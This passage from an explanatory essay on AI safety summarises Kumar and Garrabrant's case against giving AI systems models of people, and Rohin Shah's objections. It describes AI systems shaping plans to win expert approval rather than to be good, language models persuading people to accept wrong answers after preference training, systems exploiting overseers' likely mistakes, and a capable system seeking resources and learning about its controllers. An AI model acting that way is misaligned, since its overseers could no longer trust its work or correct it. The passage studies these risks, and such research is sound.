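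### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) recommend the opposite approach in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urging researchers to put more effort into safe systems that work without human models. They use the term for anything in an AI system that represents how people think, behave or judge, including imitators and reward models.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI system's work is harder to check when the system knows how people will judge it. Suppose a system designs a transport network for a new city, and experts review the plan before it is built. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about people's judgement, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what experts approve of, the plan may look good because the system designed it to win their approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies old exam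 papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of what the student knows.

For example, suppose half of all plans are good and the experts approve every good one. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved plan has a 91% chance of being good. If the system has learned to get 80% of its bad plans approved, that chance falls to 56%, though the experts are as careful as before. Language models have already done something similar. After training on human preferences, they persuaded people to accept more of their wrong answers.

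Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models would only reduce this problem. Developers who reject a bad plan, adjust the system and try again until the experts approve may still end up with a system whose plans fool experts. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it applies once per attempt and not throughout training.

They also worry about programming errors. An error that reverses the goal of a puzzle-solving system will make it fail at puzzles, but the same error in a system with a precise model of what people value could have much worse results than if the system were indifferent to those values. A faulty system with an accurate model of people would also be able to predict which mistakes its overseers are likely to make. And if a system's goals do include protecting what people value, anyone who wants to influence it can threaten those things.

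Two further arguments are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might itself have experiences, so running it could cause suffering. And because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them may develop parts that pursue goals too. This second argument is close to Krueger's worry, and Kumar and Garrabrant think it adds only a little to the risk.

Today's language models do badly by both standards. Pretraining on human text gives them a detailed knowledge of people, which Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for results, so they lose the close imitation that Cohen and Hutter rely on for safety. A pure imitator would keep that close imitation, and a program like AlphaGo Zero meets Kumar and Garrabrant's standard because it has no detailed knowledge of people.

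### What would be lost?

Kumar and Garrabrant list serious difficulties with their own proposal. It isn't clear how to use a system that knows nothing about people, or how to tell it what to do. A transport network, for example, is for people, so even a description of the task contains information about them. Some useful abilities may also be hard to copy from people without copying a lot of information about what they want.

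Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, thinks the loss of usefulness is a close to decisive argument against avoiding human models. He measures a system's information about what people want in bits. Each bit halves the number of plans the system might choose, so 20 bits are enough to pick one out of about a million. He expects the most useful systems to be those that have the most bits and interpret them correctly, but a system with that much information already has a model of people. Developers could avoid human models only if they could build less useful systems without losing out to rivals, either because everyone had agreed to do so or because one developer was far ahead. Even then, Shah doubts that a system could help its developers do anything decisive if it couldn't predict how people would respond.

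By 2021 Garrabrant had a different main reason for wanting AI systems that don't model people. Overseers of a system that works only on physics could treat any thought about people as a warning sign, but if a system's job requires thinking about people, they have to distinguish harmless thoughts from manipulative ones, which is much harder. Shah agreed that this would be harder but was more optimistic that overseers could do it.

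He also pointed out that leaving people out would mean giving up human feedback on how a system reasons, as opposed to just its results, because such feedback teaches the system a lot about people. Without it, the system has to find its own way of reasoning, which might be so alien that nobody could follow it. Such a system might be safe while it was only slightly more capable than people. But a much more capable one with goals of its own could want more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people who controlled them. It could do so quickly, and nobody would have trained it to care what those people wanted.

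Shah and Garrabrant both thought a plan without human models was unlikely to work. Shah guessed that a plan based on human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. Garrabrant still wanted researchers to keep exploring plans without human models, because he wasn't satisfied with any existing plan.
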